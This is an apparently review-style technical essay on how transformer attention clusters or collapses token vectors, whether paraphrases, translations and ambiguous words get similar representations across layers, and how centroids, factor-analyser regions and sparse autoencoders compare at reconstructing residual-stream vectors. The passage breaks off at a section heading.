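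Dong and colleagues measured how far a prompt's vectors are from being identical. They proved that after each layer of pure attention, this distance is at most a constant times the cube of its previous value, which guarantees collapse if the weights and the initial distance are small enough. The cube arises because differences between attention scores depend on differences between tokens. As the tokens become similar, all positions use nearly the same attention weights and so receive nearly the same average.

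The two-token case shows what a residual connection changes. Without one, token 1 becomes $(1-w)x_1 + w x_2$, and token 2 becomes the mirror image. The sum of the two vectors stays the same, while their difference shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2w. With a residual connection, the sum doubles and the difference grows by a factor of 2 − 2w. For two vectors of equal length, tan(φ/2) is the length of their difference divided by the length of their sum. The angle φ′ after one layer is therefore given by

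$$\tan\frac{\varphi'}{2} = (1 - 2w)\tan\frac{\varphi}{2} \quad \text{without a residual connection,}$$
$$\tan\frac{\varphi'}{2} = (1 - w)\tan\frac{\varphi}{2} \quad \text{with one.}$$

Starting from 90 degrees, with β = 1 and normalisation after every layer, the angles are:

| Layers | Without residual connection | With residual connection |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90° | 90° |
| 1 | 50° | 72° |
| 2 | 9° | 52° |
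| 3 | 0.06° | 32° |
| 4 | 0.00000002° | 18° |

As the tokens get closer, w approaches 1/2. Without a residual connection, the factor 1 − 2w then approaches zero, so a single layer removes almost all of the remaining difference. A residual connection keeps the factor at or above 1/2, which makes the collapse gradual and leaves time for separate clusters to form if attention is sharp.

The two papers also make different claims. Dong and colleagues proved only that infinitely many weight settings keep a network with residual connections from collapsing. Their simplest example sets every value matrix to zero, so attention adds nothing. They left open how far typical weights resist collapse.

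Their claim also concerns absolute distance. In the two-token case with a residual connection, the difference between the vectors never shrinks before normalisation. The tokens become similar only in direction, because their shared part doubles with each layer. A later component could still use the difference if it could detect such a small part of a long vector.

### Other value matrices

When the matrices are identities, attention only pulls tokens together. If the value matrix were minus the identity, the sign in the two-token formula would flip and the tokens would move apart. A trained head's value matrix can pull tokens together along some directions and push them apart along others.

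In *The Emergence of Clusters in Self-Attention Dynamics*, Geshkovski, Letrouit and colleagues (2023) examined several kinds of value matrix in a model without layer normalisation. The token vectors in this model can grow without limit, so most of their results describe rescaled vectors. When the value matrix is the identity, tokens from almost every starting arrangement converge to the corners of a many-sided solid, which has far fewer corners than there are tokens. They consider matrices with a single dominant direction that attention amplifies to be much closer to learned ones. With these matrices, the tokens converge to at most three parallel hyperplanes.

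A hyperplane fixes a vector's position along only one direction, so in a model with 768 dimensions, two tokens on the same hyperplane agree in one number and can differ in the other 767. Replacing such tokens with their centroid could lose almost everything about them except that one number. The more realistic case therefore gives much less reason to describe tokens by a list of clusters than the identity case does.

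### Masks and LayerNorm

Dong and colleagues also concluded that layer normalisation plays no role in preventing collapse. Wu, Ajorlou and colleagues (2024) proved in *On the Role of Attention Masks and LayerNorm in Transformers* that this does not hold in general. Their version of LayerNorm only rescales vectors, as RMSNorm does.

They first studied masks without normalisation or residual connections. Tokens still collapse exponentially if there is at least one token whose information can reach all the others, directly or through intermediate tokens. Under the causal mask of a text generator, the first token meets this condition. The bound on the distance between tokens after t layers is proportional to

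$$(1 - \varepsilon^r)^{t/r}$$

where ε is a lower limit on the attention weights that the mask allows, and r is the number of layers that the token's information needs to reach the furthest position. With ε = 0.1, the bound falls by 10% per layer when r = 1 but by only about 0.5% per layer when r = 2. Masks that restrict attention to nearby tokens have a larger r and therefore slow the collapse.

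Adding LayerNorm does not help if the value matrices only rotate or reflect vectors. For other value matrices it can. In one of their examples, two tokens with two dimensions each pass through a causal mask. The second token gives equal weight to both, and in every layer the value matrix turns a vector (a, b) into (a, b + 2a). The first token converges to (0, 1) or (0, −1), depending on where it starts. Suppose it converges to (0, 1). The second token can then come to rest at (−0.50, −0.87), because adding the two transformed vectors gives

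$$(0, 1) + (-0.50,\; -0.87 - 1) = (-0.50,\; -0.87)$$

The value matrix produces a −1 that exactly cancels the pull of the first token. LayerNorm keeps the vectors at a constant length, so the same cancellation happens in every later layer and the tokens stay 150 degrees apart.

Wu and colleagues proved that weights exist for which a causal model with LayerNorm has resting states of every possible rank, from one shared direction up to linearly independent vectors. The proof gives little indication of which of these states a prompt would reach. In their simulations, only a fairly small range of starting positions led to any particular state.

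### When clusters never merge

Even with attraction alone, separate clusters can last indefinitely in a limiting case. In *Clustered Attractor Manifolds and Dynamical Condensation in Self-Attention*, Gao, Yang and Chen (2026) analysed a model with N tokens in N dimensions, where tokens can't attend to themselves. Each update keeps 70% of the old vector and takes 30% from attention. The attention scores are β√N times the cosine similarity, so the advantage of a token's own cluster grows with N.

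The important quantity is the gap Δ, which is 1 minus the cosine similarity between a cluster and its nearest neighbour. Many small clusters survive for a number of layers proportional to

$$\frac{1}{0.3\,N}\, e^{\beta \sqrt{N}\, \Delta}$$

With β = 1 and clusters at right angles (Δ = 1), this expression is about 730 for N = 100 and about 4 million for N = 400. Any finite set of tokens may still merge eventually, but if N goes to infinity before the number of layers does, the clusters never merge.

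Gao and colleagues then started their simulations from random vectors. When β was low, all the tokens merged. At intermediate values, one large cluster formed alongside many small ones, and at high values only small ones formed. Having only small clusters wouldn't make a model much easier to describe. If each has two or three tokens, the list of centroids is a third to a half as long as the list of tokens.

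The result also depends on having enough dimensions. Gao and colleagues don't expect it to hold in the same form if the number of tokens grows while the number of dimensions stays fixed. Attention heads often compare queries and keys of only 64 dimensions, even in prompts with thousands of tokens.

Long prompts can also make attention less selective, because the weight is spread over more tokens. Rigollet describes a case in which every pair of tokens has cosine similarity ρ. As the number of tokens n grows, a single attention layer without a residual connection gives all the tokens nearly the same output direction, unless β is at least log n/(1 − ρ). For 1,000 tokens with ρ = 0.5, the threshold is about 14. Some long-context models, including versions of Qwen, increase the sharpness of attention with the logarithm of the prompt's length.

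### Trained models compared with random ones

The first evidence from a trained model came from Geshkovski and colleagues, who ran one Wikipedia paragraph through ALBERT XLarge and plotted histograms of the similarities between all pairs of tokens at several layers. The number of pairs with a similarity near 1 grew with depth, and grew further when they ran the model for 48 layers instead of its usual 24. ALBERT suits this test because it applies the same weights in every layer, as the theory assumes. But a single prompt is little evidence, and the histograms don't show which tokens belong together.

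A more extensive test appeared on the forum LessWrong in 2026. *Part 1*, the opening post of a series on this theory, covers four sizes of GPT-2 as well as BERT and ALBERT, with nine texts of about 23 to 512 tokens. The texts include passages from the *Iliad*, some Python code and a control made of repeated full stops. For GPT-2 Large and ALBERT-base, the experiments also used copies with random weights. The main measure was the share of token pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.9:

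| Model | Weights | Pairs above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| ALBERT-base at its normal 12 layers | trained | about 0% |
| ALBERT-base run for many more layers | trained | up to about 100% |
| ALBERT-base | random | 100% by about layer 3 |
| ALBERT-xlarge, up to 48 layers | trained | below about 30% |
| GPT-2 Small | trained | up to 87–97% |
| GPT-2 Large and XL | trained | about 1–16% |
| GPT-2 Large | random | about 75% |

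In both models that had a copy with random weights, the copy brought tokens together faster and more completely than the trained model did. The clearest case is ALBERT-base, whose trained weights kept tokens apart for the 12 layers it was trained to use. The tokens collapsed together only when the experiment ran the model beyond those layers. This suggests that training counteracts the architecture's tendency to pull tokens together.

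Training a language model to predict tokens should work against that pull. GPT-2 predicts the next token from the final vector at each position, so if all the vectors were the same, all the predictions would be too. Attention sinks may also help to keep tokens apart.

The interaction energy mostly rose from layer to layer in the random models, as the theory predicts, but in every trained model it fell at some layers. The theorem guarantees a steady rise only for particular matrices and without MLPs, so these falls don't contradict it. They show that those conditions don't describe trained models well, and that trained models must contain something that pushes tokens apart.

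The experiments looked for clusters directly by applying HDBSCAN to the vectors of each prompt. It placed about half of the tokens in clusters and labelled the rest as noise. The trained models had about 50 clusters per prompt, which would be about five tokens per cluster in a 500-token text. The random copy of GPT-2 Large had fewer and tighter clusters, but a similar share of its tokens were in clusters. Training therefore changed the size and spacing of the clusters more than the share of tokens that were clustered.

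These posts have not been peer-reviewed, and some of their explanations are machine-written. They describe all the models as using RMS normalisation, although GPT-2, BERT and ALBERT use LayerNorm. This mistake probably has little effect on the results, because the tests for pairs and clusters scale every vector to the same length anyway.

The thresholds are a bigger problem. HDBSCAN could count as few as two tokens as a cluster, so some clusters may have formed by chance. Two occurrences of "the" would also count, though their similarity might come entirely from their shared embedding. An offset shared across tokens can also raise the cosine similarity of unrelated tokens above 0.9, which may explain the very high figures for GPT-2 Small.

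*Part 1* also reports that the effective dimension of GPT-2 Small's vectors fell to 1.6. This figure comes from the raw vectors, so the very long vector at the first position could account for much of the drop. The comparison of trained and random weights is more convincing than any of the absolute figures, but it covers only two models.

In an ICML paper, Dong and colleagues compared three transformer architectures before and after training. When they kept only the attention layers, the tokens quickly became identical. Residual connections did the most to prevent this.

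Wu and colleagues ran 3,000 Wikipedia excerpts of 128 tokens through trained versions of BERT, GPT-2, T5 and ALBERT. In all four, the token vectors kept full rank at every layer, so no token's vector was an exact combination of the others. But the average size of the cosine similarities between them rose with depth.

Full rank rules out complete collapse but still allows clusters, since two vectors can be almost identical and still be linearly independent. Wu and colleagues also tracked the smallest singular value of the matrix of token vectors, which can be no larger than the distance between any two tokens divided by √2. It stayed well above zero in all four models, so no two tokens in a prompt became identical. Neither they nor Dong and colleagues tested whether the tokens of a trained model formed several lasting groups, the prediction that distinguishes metastable clustering from collapse.

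### Clusters of tokens and clusters of meanings

The theorems describe clustering among tokens within one prompt, not among prompts with similar meanings. In the particle model, the reviews "The film was superb" and "I loved that movie" are separate systems, because attention works only within a prompt and the tokens of one review don't pull on those of the other. Even if each review's tokens collapsed to a single point, the theorems would not imply that the two points were close together.

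Where clusters form depends on the starting positions of a prompt's tokens. Prompts that start from similar arrangements may form clusters in similar places, but two reviews with no words in common don't have to start that way. A researcher who found 50 clusters in each of a million prompts would have 50 million centroids and would still need to check whether they recur across prompts.

Complete collapse would also make a centroid less informative, because every token in a prompt would share one vector that no longer distinguished "film" from "superb".

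## Do inputs with the same meaning get similar representations?

In the middle layers of several large models, paraphrases such as "The film was superb" and "I loved that movie" tend to have vectors that are closer to each other than to those of unrelated sentences, though the vectors are almost certainly never identical. How close they are depends on the layer and on which tokens' vectors are used to represent the sentence.

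### Why two prompts almost never share a vector

*Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that in a decoder-only model, two different prompts have probability zero of ending in the same vector. This holds even though several steps inside a transformer discard information. For example, normalisation removes a vector's length, and two different sets of value vectors can have the same weighted average.

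Their theorem concerns the last token's vector after the final layer. Write $r(s; \theta)$ for this vector, where s is the prompt and θ stands for all the model's weights. The proof has five steps:

1. Attention, normalisation and an MLP with a smooth activation function are all real-analytic, which means that near any point a power series describes them exactly. Combining such functions gives another one, so $r(s; \theta)$ is a real-analytic function of the weights.
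2. For two different prompts s and s′, define $h(\theta) = \lVert r(s; \theta) - r(s'; \theta) \rVert^2$. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, like a curve drawn on a sheet of paper.
3. A single choice of weights with $h(\theta) > 0$ therefore rules out the first case. If the prompts differ in their last token, one can set the weights so that the final vector is just the embedding plus the position. If they differ earlier, one can make a head attend almost entirely to the first token that differs and copy it to the last position.
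4. Developers draw a model's initial weights at random from a continuous distribution, which has probability zero of hitting a set with no volume. The number of prompts up to a given length is finite, so this holds for all pairs at once.
5. A step of gradient descent can stretch and bend the space of weights, but it can't squash a region that has volume into one that has none, except at weights that themselves form a set with no volume. After any finite number of steps, the probability of a collision is still zero.

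For example, suppose a model has a single weight θ and represents one prompt as θ and another as θ². The two representations are equal only if θ is 0 or 1, and a number drawn at random between 0 and 2 has zero probability of being either.

The theorem assumes a real-analytic activation function. This excludes ReLU, which the original transformer used, because it has a kink at zero, but allows GELU, which GPT-2 uses. The theorem covers plain gradient descent, on the full data or in batches, with step sizes below 1, whereas most language models are trained with Adam. One can also build a collision by hand, for instance by giving two vocabulary items the same embedding. The theorem treats weights and vectors as exact real numbers, but computers round them, so two vectors that differ in theory could be equal in practice.

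### Five billion pairs without a collision

To test this, Nikolaou and colleagues sampled 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, two large text collections and Python code, and compared the last-token vectors of all 5 billion pairs. They counted a distance below 0.000001 as a collision and found none in any model or layer. These are the smallest distances for four of the models:

| Model | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
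|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.001 | 0.129 | 0.620 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.002 | 0.187 | 1.274 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.014 | 1.336 | 9.020 |
| TinyStories-33M | 0.029 | 1.434 | 2.793 |

The last column is less certain than the others, because elsewhere the paper gives 1.274 for Llama and 1.136 for Mistral. Some of the growth with depth probably comes from the vectors getting longer.

They also took the ten prompts whose vectors were closest together, extended each with every token in the vocabulary, and again found no collision in GPT-2 Small or Gemma 3 1B. They report comparing more than 343 billion pairs per model. If they compared only continuations of the same prompt, Gemma's vocabulary of about 262,000 tokens would give about that many pairs, but GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000 would give only about 13 billion.

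The vectors retain enough detail to reconstruct the prompt word for word. Nikolaou and colleagues' algorithm, SIPIT, tries candidates for the first token until one produces the observed vector at the first position, then does the same for each later token. It recovered all 100 of the 20-token prompts it was tested on from GPT-2 Small, taking 28 seconds on average. SIPIT needs the vectors at every position of one layer. The theorem implies that the last vector alone is enough in principle, but nobody has an efficient method for recovering the prompt from it.

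So a transformer never discards a review's wording and keeps only its meaning. But the theorem also applies to a model with random weights, which has learned no meanings, and to prompts that differ by a single comma. It also allows different vectors to be extremely close. A typical vector in Llama-3-8B has a length of about 12. Two vectors of that length at a distance of 0.129, the smallest in the middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B, would have a cosine similarity of 0.99994. We therefore can't tell from injectivity whether vectors cluster. We need to compare the distances between paraphrases with other distances.

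### Paraphrases from layer to layer

Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026) made the most detailed comparison in *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*. They studied DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters, using about 2,000 English sentences of at most ten words. ChatGPT paraphrased each one. For example, "We must carefully observe the rules" became "The rules must be followed with care". They represented each sentence by the vectors of its last three tokens, either joined end to end or averaged.

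They measured similarity by comparing neighbours, which avoids the problem that an offset shared by all tokens inflates cosine similarity. For sentence i, let $n_X(i)$ be its nearest neighbour among the original sentences, and let $\text{rank}_P(i, j)$ be 1 if paraphrase j is the nearest neighbour of paraphrase i, 2 if it is the second nearest, and so on. Swapping the two sets gives $n_P$ and $\text{rank}_X$. With N sentences, the measure is

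$$1 - \frac{1}{N^2}\left(\sum_i \text{rank}_P(i, n_X(i)) + \sum_i \text{rank}_X(i, n_P(i))\right)$$

If every sentence and its paraphrase have matching nearest neighbours, every rank is 1 and the result is almost 1. If the two sets are unrelated, the average rank is about N/2 and the result is about 0. Acevedo and colleagues confirmed that randomly paired sentences scored 0 at every layer.

The similarity between sentences and their paraphrases was low in the early layers, rose in the middle layers, and stayed high until it fell at the last layer. It was higher for averaged vectors than for joined ones, probably because averaging removes differences in word order. Qwen2 7B and Gemma 3 12B gave broadly similar results, although in Gemma the similarity peaked earlier and then dipped.

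This is good evidence that the central layers arrange sentences by something that survives rewording. Shared words such as "rules" can't be the whole explanation, since they should matter most in the early layers, where the similarity was low. But if "The film was superb" is closest to "The acting was excellent", the measure checks only whether their paraphrases are also close to each other. It never compares a sentence with its own paraphrase, so the score could be 1 even if all the paraphrases were far from all the originals.

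In a second test, Acevedo and colleagues ranked all the paraphrases by their cosine similarity to each sentence. At the best layer, the correct paraphrase ranked in the top three for 85% of sentences, compared with about 0.15% expected by chance.

They then tried to remove the meaning. They translated each sentence into Arabic, Chinese, German, Italian, Spanish and Turkish, and averaged the vectors of the six translations to get a "semantic centroid" T. The English sentence and its paraphrase were not part of this average. From each English vector X they subtracted its component along T:

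$$X - \frac{X \cdot T}{\lVert T \rVert^2}\,T$$

For comparison, they did the same with the centroid of an unrelated sentence, and with a "syntactic centroid" averaged over other sentences with the same sequence of parts of speech.

| Direction removed | Correct paraphrase in the top three |
|---|---|
| None | 85% |
| The sentence's own meaning | 66% |
| An unrelated sentence's meaning | 83% |
| The sentence's own syntax | 90% |

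Each figure is for the layer that gave the best result. Removing the meaning direction also lowered the neighbour-based similarity, most strongly in the middle layers. The drop to 66% must come mostly from information specific to the sentence, because removing an unrelated sentence's centroid had little effect, even though both centroids contain the offset that all tokens share. The remaining 66% may depend on words that the paraphrase kept, or on aspects of meaning that a single averaged direction misses.

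Removing the syntax direction made paraphrases easier to find. This fits the earlier example of the two banks, where a shared word form and position outweighed a shared meaning.

Recall can be high even when groups are loose. In the central layers, the semantic and syntactic centroids together accounted for at most about 40% of a vector's squared length. Suppose two vectors of length 1 share a part that makes up 40% of their squared length and have nothing else in common. Their cosine similarity is 0.4 and their distance is 1.10, compared with 1.41 for two unrelated vectors. Each could easily be the other's nearest neighbour among thousands of sentences, but their centroid would leave out more than half of each vector.

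### When an edit misses the paraphrase

Some methods for correcting facts in a language model depend on paraphrases having similar representations. *Representation Interventions Enable Lifelong Knowledge Memory Control in LLMs* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes one such method. For each question to be corrected, the system stores the last token's vector at one chosen layer and a small learned change to the model's activations at that layer. When a new question arrives, the system finds the stored vector with the highest cosine similarity and applies the corresponding change if the similarity exceeds a threshold.

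In their LLaMA and Qwen models, the Euclidean distance between a question and its paraphrase was clearly smaller than between random questions. The system applied the right change to most paraphrases, even after many edits. Random questions are an easy comparison because they usually differ in topic as well as wording. Liu and colleagues also report that the effect holds when word overlap is misleading.

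The paraphrases had similar vectors, but a change trained on the exact vector of one question could fail on a paraphrase of it. Liu and colleagues therefore added random noise to the stored vector during training, so that the change would work throughout a small region around it. These failures suggest that replacing a paraphrase's vector with a neighbouring centroid could also change the answer.

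### An extra space in a program

Code provides cleaner paraphrases than English, because we can change how a program looks and be certain that its meaning stays the same. *TOKDRIFT* (Li, Deng and Nie, 2025) applied 24 such changes to Java and Python programs. Six changed how the names of variables and functions were written, for example from `closestPair` to `closest_pair`, and 18 added spaces that the language ignores. An added space can change how a model splits the text. One tokeniser split ".factorial" into ".factor" and "ial", but with a space after the dot it produced "." and " factorial".

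Li and colleagues tested nine models on fixing, summarising and translating code. On average, the naming changes turned a correct output into an incorrect one, or the reverse, for 9.3% of the affected programs, and the spacing changes did so for 8.3%.

They also took the most accurate model, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder, and compared its vectors at the last token of each changed piece of text before and after the rewrite. Cosine similarity was near 0 at the input, rose and mostly levelled off at high values in the middle layers, and fell again at the output. Acevedo and colleagues found the same pattern for English paraphrases. The pattern is less surprising here, since the code around the changed piece was nearly the same in both versions.

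Adding a space between ")" and "." or inside "()" did not fit the pattern, because the vectors stayed far apart even in the middle layers. Li and colleagues conclude that the model treats the spaced and usual forms as different in meaning. The training data may also have contained too few spaced forms for the model to learn that the two are equivalent. In their counts of code on GitHub, the spaced forms were only about 0.1% as common as the usual ones, the lowest ratios among the changes they counted.

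The middle-layer vectors were similar for most of the rewrites, but the same model's output changed between correct and incorrect for 8.3% of programs under the naming changes and 5.7% under the spacing changes. High similarity at one position therefore doesn't guarantee the same behaviour, perhaps partly because the later layers also use vectors at other positions, which Li and colleagues did not compare.

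### The same question in six languages

Translations share even fewer words than paraphrases, so they are a harder test. In *LINGUAMAP*, Tamo, Carlander-Reuterfelt and colleagues (2026) gave two models the same exam questions in English, Spanish, French, Arabic, Hindi and Japanese. They averaged the vectors of all the tokens in each prompt and computed the cosine similarity between the English average and each of the others.

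In Qwen3 32B, similarity from layer 6 to layer 55 was about 0.99 for Spanish and French, 0.95 to 0.97 for Arabic and Japanese, and just under 0.9 for Hindi. It fell slightly after layer 55. In Bloom 7.1B, similarity was 0.97 to 0.99 in the middle layers, but between layers 24 and 30 it dropped as low as 0.42 for Hindi and 0.36 for Arabic.

The high values are weaker evidence of shared meaning than they seem. Averaging over many tokens inflates cosine similarity when the tokens share an offset, and exam questions also have similar formats. Without figures for different questions in the same two languages, we can't tell how much of the 0.99 reflects the content of the question. The late drop in Bloom is easier to interpret, because a constant shared offset can't cause a drop. Near the output, a model has to produce words in one language, so its vectors for different languages separate.

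Acevedo and colleagues' results more strongly support the idea of shared meaning across languages. On their neighbour-based measure, where unrelated sentences score 0, English sentences and their translations followed much the same curve as English paraphrases. Removing the average of six translations also made English paraphrases harder to find, which would happen only if the English and foreign vectors shared a component specific to the sentence.

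### The same story under a different instruction

A text's vector can also change with what the prompt asks about it. In *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior*, Cheng and Kriegeskorte (2026) gave OPT-2.7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 8B the same texts after different instructions, such as "What topic is this text about?" and "What emotion does this text express?" They recorded the vector of the prompt's last token at every layer, and did the same with images in three models that can process them.

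The normalised squared distance between a text's two vectors was at most about 0.01 in early layers and grew with depth to between 0.1 and 1 near the output. Much of the change was a shift common to all the texts, which would not change the k-means clusters. But the texts also moved relative to one another. In the top layers, texts with the same emotion were closer together after the question about emotion than after the one about topic.

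If the same holds for film reviews, "The film was superb" would be nearer to other texts about films after a question about topic, and nearer to other praise after a question about opinion. A list of clusters built from one kind of prompt may therefore not fit another, especially in late layers. This doesn't show that paraphrases receive different vectors, because the whole prompts differ in meaning.

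### One word, two senses

The reverse problem occurs when a model gives similar vectors to different meanings. *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (Scott, Pat and Liesaputra, 2026) examines this using words such as "bank", which has two unrelated meanings, and "mouse", whose meaning has spread from animals to computers. Depending on the model, the study used 156 to 167 pairs of sentences for words like "bank" and 86 to 94 for words like "mouse".

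At each layer, they took the vectors at the ambiguous word itself and computed the cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine similarity. They also applied the model's final step early to get next-token probabilities from each layer. To compare the two sets of probabilities, P and Q, they used the KL divergence, $\sum_i P_i \log(P_i/Q_i)$, which is 0 when P and Q are the same. For words with unrelated meanings, the distances were:

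| Model | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small (mean) | 0.069 | 0.215 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.2 3B (median) | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5 32B (median) | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.42 |

In all three models, the two vectors moved apart until the middle layers and then partly back together, except in Qwen's final layer, where the distance between them rose again. The predictions kept diverging, and in GPT-2 Small the KL divergence rose from 2.1 in the early layers to 10.7 in the middle layers and 16.5 in the late ones. Words with related meanings followed the same pattern.

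The late vectors are far from identical, and in Llama and Qwen they are at least as far apart as in the early layers. A cosine distance of 0.167 corresponds to an angle of about 34 degrees, 0.42 to about 55 degrees and 0.48 to about 59 degrees.

Part of the late fall in distance may also be unrelated to the words' senses. Scott and colleagues did not correct for the offset that all tokens share, but they argue that it is strongest in the middle layers, where they found the largest distances. In GPT-2, however, the offset is largest relative to the rest of the vector at the last layer, and this alone would lower every cosine distance there.

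The sentences are also a problem because all three models have a causal mask. The vector at "bank" in "The bank of the river was muddy" can't reflect the river, which comes later. In another pair from the study, "I need a pen for writing" and "I need a pen for pigs", the vectors at "pen" must be identical at every layer because the preceding words are the same. Such pairs lower the average distance at every layer but can't create its rise and fall. Where the clue comes after the word, any distance measures the effect of the earlier words instead of the sense.

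As a control, Scott and colleagues used pairs of sentences with the same words in a different order, such as "The cat chased the mouse" and "The mouse chased the cat". In Llama's middle layers, the vectors for a repeated word differed by only 0.22, compared with 0.55 for the ambiguous words, so word order alone doesn't explain the distances. Two different sentences about river banks would be a better comparison, because their words would differ as much as the words in a river sentence and a money sentence do.

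Scott and colleagues tested whether the late vectors still determined the predictions by copying the ambiguous word's vector from one sentence into the other and letting the model finish. They counted how many of the ten most likely next tokens matched those of the sentence the vector came from. For words with unrelated meanings, 23% to 34% matched when they copied early vectors, 66% to 79% when they copied middle ones, and 95% to 97% when they copied late ones.

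They take this as evidence that the late differences, though smaller, cause the difference in output. That is correct, but the late result is close to guaranteed, because a transformer computes the next-token probabilities at a position entirely from the last layer's vector at that position. Copying this vector must therefore copy the prediction. The result for the middle layers is more informative, because later attention steps could have overridden the copied vector with information from the rest of the new sentence, and mostly they did not.

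### Small distances with large effects

The study of ambiguous words shows that vectors can get closer while predictions diverge. Even two final vectors with a cosine similarity of 0.98 can give very different predictions. Suppose each has length 30 after normalisation, which is typical for Llama-3-8B. They are then 6 apart. Suppose also that the output vectors of two candidate words differ by a vector of length 1, pointing in the same direction as the difference between the final vectors. The gap between the words' scores then changes by 6 from one final vector to the other. If the gap is 3 for the first final vector and −3 for the second, the first word's probability relative to the second word falls from 95% to 5%.

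Most clustering methods would group these two vectors together, and their centroid would give both candidates the same score, as with "was" and "were". A researcher can't rule this out by choosing a strict similarity threshold, because the effect of a difference depends on its direction as well as its length. The same difference of length 6 would not change the gap between the candidates' scores if it were at right angles to the difference between their output vectors.

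Paraphrases cause the opposite problem. In early layers, a list of clusters would need separate entries for "film" and "movie" even where the difference doesn't matter to the reader. In the central layers, one entry might cover both reviews, but it would omit their wording, which the vectors still contain and the model may need to continue the text. For example, the next token is probably a full stop or "and" after "superb", but it could well be "because" after "movie".

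## Clusters, directions or regions: which description loses least

Describing a vector by directions, regions or curved surfaces loses less of it than describing it by a centroid, but also requires recording more about it. Shafran and colleagues measured this trade-off most directly, by reconstructing the same vectors with centroids alone, with regions and with sparse autoencoders (SAEs).

### How a mixture of factor analysers works

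Their model treats every vector x as a draw from one of K regions. If it comes from region k, then

$$x = \mu_k + W_k z + \varepsilon$$

As before, $\mu_k$ is the region's centroid, z gives the vector's position along the local directions in $W_k$ (ten in the main experiments), and ε is the remaining noise. Because z and ε follow normal distributions, each region is a cloud of points around its centroid, stretched along its own local directions. Its covariance is $C_k = W_k W_k^T + \Psi$, where Ψ is a diagonal matrix of noise variances that all regions share.

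To find the region a vector belongs to, one compares how probable each region makes it:

$$R_k(x) = \frac{\pi_k\, \mathcal{N}(x \mid \mu_k, C_k)}{\sum_i \pi_i\, \mathcal{N}(x \mid \mu_i, C_i)}$$

Here $\mathcal{N}$ is the normal density and $\pi_k$ is the share of all vectors that the model expects in region k.

A mixture model that accounts for each region's shape can assign a point to a different region than k-means does. Suppose region A has its centroid at (0, 0), with a standard deviation of 5 horizontally and 1 vertically, and region B has its centroid at (6, 3), with a standard deviation of 1 in both directions. The point (5, 0) is 3.2 from B's centroid and 5 from A's, so k-means would assign it to B. But A is spread widely in the horizontal direction, and if the two regions have equal shares, the mixture gives A a probability of 95%. Using A's single local coordinate, the model then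 reconstructs the point as (4.8, 0), only 0.2 from the original.

Shafran and colleagues trained such mixtures on 100 million residual stream vectors from the Pile. They ran k-means on a sample of 4 million to get starting centroids, then used gradient descent to adjust the centroids, local directions, noise and shares together so that the training vectors were as probable as possible. They trained mixtures with 1,000, 8,000 and 32,000 regions for two layers each of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B.

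The researcher still chooses the number of regions, and training does not test for gaps between them. A mixture can cover a continuous cloud with overlapping regions, just as k-means can divide an evenly filled line into quarters. A good fit therefore shows that regions describe the vectors well, but not that the vectors form separate groups.

### Regions for a word and regions for a theme

To find out what the regions contain, Shafran and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini, an OpenAI model, 25 typical contexts for each of several hundred regions. The model labelled a region narrow if the contexts shared a specific word or pattern, and broad if they shared a theme. In a check of 29 regions, three human annotators agreed with all of its labels.

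Increasing the number of regions made most of them narrow in Gemma, but in Llama most stayed broad even with 32,000 regions. If this holds for our two reviews, "film" and "movie" are more likely to share a region in Llama than in Gemma. Shafran and colleagues suggest that architecture, including normalisation and attention design, may partly explain the difference. Gemma 2 normalises both the input and the output of each sublayer, while Llama normalises only the input. But the two models also differ in size and training data, so comparing them can't isolate the cause.

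One theme often seems to span several regions, even broad ones, so regions don't correspond one-to-one with meanings. GPT-5-mini compared each of 670 regions from the mixtures of 8,000 with the three whose centroids were nearest. It judged that 61% had at least one neighbour on the same theme, 36% had at least two and 20% had three. For example, separate regions for happiness and surprise belonged to a larger neighbourhood of emotions. A rate for randomly chosen regions would make these figures easier to interpret.

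The local directions contain information that the centroid leaves out. Moving a vector towards the centroid of the "National" region made words such as "Association", "Institute" and "Museum" more likely to come next. One local direction raised the probability of "League", "Football" and "Hockey", another of "Register" and "Historic", and a third of "Commission" and "Congress". With only the centroid, the model could still predict that an organisation's name was probably coming, but would lose much of the information about which kind.

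These labels for single directions are less reliable than the labels for regions. Rotating the columns of $W_k$ among themselves doesn't change the fit, so the fit determines only the ten-dimensional space they span. Human annotators also agreed much less about the directions, with an average kappa of 0.29 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

### How much the centroids leave out

Shafran and colleagues measured reconstruction error on 10 million vectors from Wikipedia. The table gives the mean squared error per entry. Errors are not comparable between rows because vectors differ in length between layers and models.

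| Model and layer | 1,000 centroids | 32,000 centroids | 1,000 regions | 32,000 regions | SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 6 | 1.530 | 1.104 | 1.098 | 0.800 | 0.592 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 18 | 7.629 | 5.966 | 5.430 | 4.477 | 4.595 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 8 | 0.007 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.004 | 0.023 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 22 | 0.086 | 0.066 | 0.064 | 0.045 | 0.038 |

In every row, 1,000 regions did at least as well as 32,000 centroids alone. Each region has a centroid and ten local directions, so the regions require 11,000 stored vectors instead of 32,000, but they also require ten extra numbers for every token.

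Adding centroids reduces the error slowly. In Gemma's layer 6, using 32 times as many centroids lowered it by only 28%. At that rate, halving the remaining error would take about 50 million centroids, or one for every two vectors in the training set. One would expect this slow decline if the vectors vary independently in many ways within each cluster.

The paper states that SAEs had the lowest error in every setting, but its figures contradict this for two of the four layers. In Llama's layer 8, even 1,000 centroids had less than a third of the SAE's error. Such a large error is hard to believe for an SAE with 131,000 directions, and may come from a mismatch in how the comparison used the SAE. In the other three layers, the SAE clearly beat centroids alone and roughly matched or beat the largest mixture.

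### The centroid-only test

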